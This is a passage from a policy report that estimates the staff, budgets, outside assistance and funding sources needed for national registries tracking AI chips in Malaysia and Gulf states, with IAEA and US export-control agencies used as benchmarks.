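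Tracking software also raises fears of outside access and control. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety replies that the Chip Security Act explicitly does not require a kill switch, and that timing a signal gives nobody hidden access. This answers the technical objection better than the political one, since a Gulf government may still not want an American company to receive daily reports from its servers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that badly designed controls could erode foreign trust in American chips. Physical counts are the natural alternative, and the Center for AI Safety also recommends on-site audits for data centers with no internet connection.

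Foreign law gives operators their best argument for refusing to share their records. An American cloud company may hold chips for the US military or intelligence agencies under contracts that forbid it to discuss those chips. In some proceedings, a Chinese company needs the Chinese government's approval before it gives foreign authorities data stored in China. Companies that already have to report to the US government will also worry that the two governments will compare their figures and treat every difference as a lie.

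Most commercial secrecy clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, so a statute would work better than a voluntary request. Where secrecy terms don't allow such disclosures, the host state could negotiate exemptions with the other government and record exempt chips as a single total per site, which the other government confirms in writing. Differences between two sets of honest figures are easier to handle. The law could give operators 30 days to correct an error without penalty, provided they report it before an inspector finds it.

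## Staff, skills and money for a working registry

Even if operators keep the inventories, a host state needs its own staff to check them. The author estimates that Malaysia could run a registry with about 33 staff for $2.9 million a year, and that a Gulf state with a few very large campuses would need about 30 staff and $7 million a year. The real costs could be a third of these estimates or more than triple them, because most of the inputs are assumptions. Even the highest total is small compared with the price of the chips.

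### What comparable agencies spend

Physical inspection of data centers is possible today but labor-intensive, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so staff pay will probably be the largest cost. The closest benchmarks come from nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA publishes yearly figures for its safeguards department, and from US export control. Figures for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are in its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) and in testimony by its head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

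| Agency | Year | Scope | Staff or posts | Budget | Budget per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards department | 2023 | Nuclear verification in 190 states | 848 | €190m | €224,000 |
| BIS, whole agency | 2024 | Licensing, enforcement, supply-chain security | 585 | $191m | $326,000 |
| BIS enforcement unit | 2026 | Investigations and end-use checks | 299 | $122m | $408,000 |
| BIS enforcement unit | 2027 (requested) | The same | 669 | $301m | $450,000 |
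| FANR (UAE) | 2026 | All nuclear and radiation regulation | 245 | Not in its briefings | – |

The IAEA's €190 million paid for 3,136 verifications at 1,367 facilities and other locations, or about €61,000 per verification. This average is a poor guide to the price of a data center visit because the money also paid for 1,376 surveillance cameras, 1,768 satellite images and the handling of more than a thousand nuclear and environmental samples.

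The department's ratio of inspectors to other staff, about one to two, is more useful. According to the IAEA, roughly 275 of the department's 870 or so people are inspectors who regularly go into the field. Verification took 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 52 per inspector, so a budget that assumes inspectors are on site most of the year is probably too optimistic.

BIS has a much broader job than a chip registry would. In fiscal year 2024 it completed over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries, an average of about 24 per country across all kinds of controlled goods. In mid-2025 it had only 12 officers abroad, working from ten cities that included Singapore and Dubai but none in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. By July 2026 it had 25, and Kessler asked Congress for 65.

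These officers are expensive. The 2026 request put overseas enforcement at $19.5 million when BIS planned to have 30 officers abroad. If that line covers nothing else, each costs about $650,000 a year. (BIS did not get all it asked for. It requested $303 million for the whole agency in 2026 and received $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law.)

BIS also shows the risks of understaffing. Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with six to ten for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work, and BIS said this kept them from addressing many potential violations. GAO found that BIS had grown from 403 to 585 funded positions between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. A chip agency can plan more easily because its workload depends mainly on the number of sites, visits per site and days per visit.

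In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated the burden of inspecting AI chips worldwide by comparing it with that of IAEA inspections. The IAEA makes about 2,900 inspections a year, while the world had perhaps 100 to 1,000 large data centers. Baker estimated that interruptions to data centers would cost 0.006 percent of world output, compared with 0.002 percent for nuclear plants. He concluded that direct inspection costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, meaning less than ten times as large.

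Baker warned readers not to treat these calculations as robust, and they give no total in dollars. He was also looking for violations involving 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a host state that wants to notice 150 missing chips has to check a much larger share of its stock. But he assumed a world with 2.5 billion chips, over 100 times the number Epoch AI has counted, and that examining one chip would take 100 chips out of use for a day. Both assumptions make inspection look more burdensome than it would be now.

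### The jobs

The staff numbers below are the author's central estimates for Malaysia and for a Gulf state with five large campuses.

| Job | Main tasks | Malaysia | Gulf state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware inspector | Read serial numbers, watch exits, follow up mismatches | 10 | 8 |
| Registry data staff | Reconcile operators' reports, transfers and scrapping | 6 | 4 |
| Customs analyst | Match import declarations with makers' shipping lists | 4 | 2 |
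| Data-center engineer | Check power use and operators' explanations, testify in court | 3 | 4 |
| Lawyer | Draft rules, handle penalties and secrecy terms | 2 | 2 |
| Software and security specialist | Run and protect the database | 4 | 6 |
| Management, training and office staff | Plan visits, train recruits, handle pay and contracts | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **33** | **30** |

Inspectors have to work in teams. Baker suggests that some watch the exits of rooms and buildings while others count, so that nobody can move chips out unseen. Engineers would check power use and the site's security, two tasks that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes. For a registry, the security check needs to establish only whether the building is secure enough to prevent chip theft. The paper notes that this may be easy to judge, while judging whether hackers could steal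 the AI models inside is much harder.

BIS had 33 technical staff to support about 150 criminal investigators, or roughly one for every five. The technical staff determine whether goods need a licence and serve as technical witnesses. At the same ratio, ten inspectors would need two engineers. The estimate for Malaysia includes three, so that one resignation does not halve the team.

For 2027, BIS asked for 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, 38 engineers and 40 officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A chip agency should need proportionally far fewer investigators if it can refer suspected smuggling cases to the police or customs. Otherwise its inspectors will spend their time preparing prosecutions.

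Customs analysts and data staff should be fairly easy to find, since customs services and accounting firms already train people for similar work. Data-center engineers and security specialists are scarcer because operators building new sites want the same people. The author assumes that operators spend about $120,000 a year on an experienced engineer in Malaysia and $250,000 in the Gulf, including overheads. A Malaysian ministry paying ordinary civil-service salaries could not match that. A statutory body with its own income, like Malaysia's Securities Commission, would have more freedom to do so.

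### An estimate for Malaysia

The estimate starts from the 117 approved projects that Malaysiakini reported. That figure overstates the number of sites working today but leaves out small firms that keep chips in an office or a university server room, so the errors partly cancel out.

The author assumes that each visit takes 12 person-days: one to prepare, nine on site (three inspectors for three days) and two to write up. Visiting all 117 sites once a year therefore takes 1,404 person-days. An inspector who works 180 days a year, after leave, training and office duties, can cover 15 sites, so the agency needs eight inspectors. FANR spends almost as much time, nearly 1,300 person-days, on one nuclear plant.

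Eight inspectors would together have only 36 working days a year left to follow up mismatches, and would soon have the same backlog as BIS's agents. If one visit in five leaves a problem that takes 15 person-days to resolve, the agency needs two more inspectors. The data staff would receive 468 reports a year if each site reported quarterly. At two days per report, these would occupy just over five people, leaving most of a sixth person's time for transfers and scrapped chips.

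Every input in the table is the author's assumption except the 117 sites.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 60 | 117 | 117 |
| Visits per site per year | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person-days per visit | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Routine person-days | 480 | 1,404 | 4,680 |
| Inspectors, including follow-up | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Other staff | 10 | 23 | 40 |
| Cost per post | $30,000 | $45,000 | $80,000 |
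| Total pay and overheads | $0.4m | $1.5m | $5.6m |
| Software and its security | $0.3m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| Travel, training, equipment | $0.1m | $0.4m | $1.2m |
| **Total per year** | **$0.8m** | **$2.9m** | **$9.3m** |

The central total would buy about 93 H100-equivalents at 2025 prices, so a registry that prevented the loss of 150 chips a year would protect hardware worth more than its budget.

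The cost per post affects the total most. Doubling one assumption at a time changes the central estimate as follows:

| Assumption doubled | New total |
|---|---|
| Cost per post | $4.4m |
| Number of staff other than inspectors | $3.9m |
| Software and its security | $3.9m |
| Visits per site | $3.5m |

Inspecting less often is therefore a poor way to save money. A second visit to every site each year would cost only about $600,000, including travel. The agency could also afford better pay if it limited the raises to jobs that require scarce skills. Spending $120,000 instead of $45,000 on each of the seven engineers and software specialists would add $525,000, about a third of the cost of doubling everyone's pay.

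The published benchmarks suggest that the central estimate may be too low, but not by enough to make a registry unaffordable. If Malaysian inspectors spent only 52 days a year on site, as the IAEA's do, routine visits would require 21 inspectors instead of eight, and the total would rise to about $3.5 million. That is probably too pessimistic, since a trip from Kuala Lumpur to Johor takes less time than one from Vienna to Abu Dhabi. At BIS's cost of $408,000 per post, 33 staff would cost $13.5 million, but BIS pays American salaries and employs criminal investigators.

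The agency could also make fewer visits by choosing small sites at random. If 60 of the 117 sites were small and inspectors visited a third of those each year, routine visits would fall from 117 to 77, which six inspectors could handle. Owners of small sites would still not know whether they would be inspected that year. The IAEA reports that its recent planning has relied more on technology and better random selection, and that the expected number of field verifications stayed the same or fell in almost all the states concerned.

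Starting up would cost more. The author assumes $2 million to build the database, $1.5 million for five foreign experts to help with the first census, and $500,000 for legal drafting and initial training. Donors would find this one-off $4 million easier to fund than permanent salaries.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the government also buy broken chips from their owners at a reduced price, so that it can certify their destruction. If Malaysia had 200,000 chips and 0.45 percent failed each year, it would have to buy 900 a year, which would cost $180,000 at an assumed $200 each. That may be worthwhile, because owners would have less reason to pass a "dead" chip to a repair shop that could revive it.

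Operators would also bear some costs. Most of the 300 chips in a random sample would be in different servers. If reading the labels meant shutting down 300 eight-GPU servers for an hour each, the operator would lose 2,400 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour. Checking signed replies from running chips would avoid most of that loss.

### A Gulf state with five campuses

The Gulf estimate assumes five campuses with 100,000 chips each and 20 smaller sites. The usual sample of 300 chips would be too small for a campus, because inspectors could reliably notice a loss only if it reached about 1 percent, or 1,000 chips. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing 150 missing chips, they would have to check about 1,980.

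If an inspector can check 100 chips a day, checking 2,000 takes 20 person-days. The author allows another 20 for watching exits, checking random racks and comparing records, and ten for preparation and writing up, which brings each visit to 50 person-days. According to an IAEA article that Baker cites, an annual inventory check at a large nuclear plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for seven to 14 days, or as many as 140 person-days. A chip count should take less time because inspectors do not have to weigh or sample anything.

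Routine inspections would take 1,240 person-days a year, with four visits to each campus and one to each smaller site. Follow-up would take another 120, so the agency would need eight inspectors. That is close to Malaysia's ten, although the agency would cover only about a fifth as many sites.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days per campus per year | 50 | 200 | 1,300 |
| Inspectors, including follow-up | 3 | 8 | 39 |
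| Total staff | 13 | 30 | 80 |
| Cost per post | $120,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Total pay and overheads | $1.6m | $4.5m | $20.0m |
| Software and its security | $0.8m | $2.0m | $5.0m |
| Travel, training, equipment | $0.2m | $0.5m | $2.0m |
| **Total per year** | **$2.6m** | **$7.0m** | **$27.0m** |

In the high case, every campus gets as much inspection as FANR gives Barakah. That is more than a building full of servers needs, but the yearly cost would still be less than 0.2 percent of the chips' value, which is about $15.5 billion at 2025 prices. Pay again affects the total most. Doubling the cost per post would add $4.5 million to the central total, while doubling the inspection work would add about $1.2 million.

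Cameras at the loading docks would be practical because there are so few large sites. The IAEA received data remotely from 165 nuclear facilities in 2023, and in the year to June 2025 it approved routine remote data transmission at the UAE's reactors. Emirati officials therefore already have experience with monitoring equipment that sends data outside the plant. Cameras could show servers leaving between inspections, but someone has to review the images and compare them with the transfer records.

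Software is a larger share of the budget in the Gulf because a leaked list of chip locations would be more dangerous there. Some of the money should pay for links to customs and other government databases. FANR recently connected its vehicle inspection system to the federal traffic and licensing system, which cut licensing time from five days to 15 minutes, according to Aletihad. A similar link could add a server to the register as soon as it clears customs, instead of waiting for the operator's next quarterly report.

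### Help at each stage

A new agency needs different kinds of help as it develops. The periods below are the author's suggestions for a state whose legislature acts quickly.

| Stage | Outside help | What the host should do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Law, months 1–6 | A model statute and a visiting lawyer | Decide on powers, penalties and the agency's independence |
| Database, months 3–12 | Software shared with other host states | Control access and pay for upkeep |
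| First census, months 6–18 | Seconded inspectors and engineers | Choose the samples and keep the results |
| Routine work, from month 18 | Joint inspections at a few sites | Run all other inspections |
| Review, around month 24 | A peer review mission | Publish the recommendations and deadlines |

These stages overlap to avoid the slow start that COMPASS had. A chip agency can start designing its database before the law passes, because it will need each chip's serial number, owner and site whatever the law's final wording. COMPASS's internal quarterly evaluation, which the IAEA says compares progress with each country's workplan, would be worth keeping.

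Sharing software would save the most money. If five countries split a system that cost $2 million a year to run, each would pay $400,000, well below the $1 million in Malaysia's central estimate. The countries would have to agree on common definitions, and each should hold its own encryption keys so that no other government could read its list.

A peer review is cheap by comparison. Six reviewers for seven working days might cost $100,000, including preparation and travel. Joint inspections are useful because a foreign official who has read the serial numbers alongside local inspectors can vouch for the count in their own country.

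### Who could provide it

The exporter state has the clearest reason to help, because BIS has a mandate to check where American chips are. BIS also receives licence applications and suppliers' reports. But it might use what it learned from a host's registry to punish companies there, some of which compete with American cloud firms. Kessler also told Congress that its enforcement resources are "spread too thin". BIS would help most by giving advance notice of shipments and doing a few joint inspections a year. The State Department's export control programme already pays for legal drafting.

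Nvidia and the server makers know the hardware best, and they can supply serial numbers and teach inspectors to recognize a replica at little cost. But no law gives them a public duty to account for chips in Malaysia or the Gulf, and they could lose a customer if inspectors find that chips were diverted. They should therefore have no part in choosing samples or judging an operator's explanation for missing chips.

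An international body would have fewer commercial interests, but none has a mandate to inspect AI chips. The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material, and its member states would have to agree to extend it and pay for the extra work. The agency proposed a budget increase for inflation, but member states approved *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) with no nominal growth and €171.4 million a year for nuclear verification. Host states could still hire retired IAEA inspectors, who know how to reconcile accounts and question a plant manager. For imports, the World Customs Organization already trains customs officers to recognize strategic goods.

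AI security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Their staff understand large computing clusters and do not sell chips, so they could test whether the registry's software is secure. Later they could help check records of how chips are used. But counting servers abroad is outside their usual work, and some institutes also have conflicts of interest. For example, the American institute is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS.

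Other host states may be the best source of reviewers. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are among the 18 partner states that help with COMPASS, so their governments already lend expertise in accounting for sensitive goods. But host states also compete with one another for data centers. A reviewer from the UAE might be too harsh on a rival such as Malaysia, or too gentle if Malaysians were due to review the UAE next. A team with at least two members from countries that aren't competing for data centers would reduce both risks.

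### Who could pay

In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, argued that new enforcement agents at BIS would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. His argument has some long-run support, since BIS says each agent has generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012.

Income from fines varies too much from year to year for a small agency to rely on. In fiscal year 2024, BIS's enforcement unit collected about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, roughly an eighth of its $86 million budget. According to Kessler, the penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Big years depend on a few big cases, such as the $252 million settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, but a host state's registry would mostly deal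 with late forms. If fines funded its inspectors, the registry would also have a reason to punish honest mistakes instead of helping operators correct them.

The national budget is the simplest source of funding for the first two years, when the agency has no income. After that, relying on yearly appropriations carries the same risk the IAEA now faces, that the budget will be frozen while the workload grows. The IAEA pays for inspections from its regular budget but depends heavily on donors to develop new capabilities, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. A chip agency in that position would struggle to keep up with new hardware.

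The United States could get good value by paying part of the registry's cost. One American officer abroad seems to cost $650,000, which would employ 14 people at a Malaysian registry at the pay assumed here. Registry staff could not replace the officer, who provides an independent check, but a modest grant to the registry would make each American visit more productive, because the officer could arrive with a list of serial numbers instead of spending the first day finding out what was in the building.

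A fee on operators is the best permanent source of funding. In the Gulf example, $14 per chip per year would cover the central budget. The same fee would cover Malaysia's budget if the country had 200,000 chips. That chip count is a guess, because the government does not know the real number. A data center with 10,000 H100s would pay $140,000 a year on hardware worth about $310 million, and a firm with 200 chips would pay $2,800. Hyperscalers might object to the inspections, but they would be unlikely to move a campus to avoid a fee this small.

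Charging by the chip gives operators a small reason to report fewer of them. It would also be impossible in Malaysia's first year, when there is no register yet. The government could instead charge by the size of each data center's electricity connection, which the electricity suppliers already know. At $14,000 per megawatt, the 10-megawatt site would pay the same $140,000. Buildings full of ordinary servers would need a discount, which their owners could get by letting an inspector confirm that the buildings contain no AI chips.
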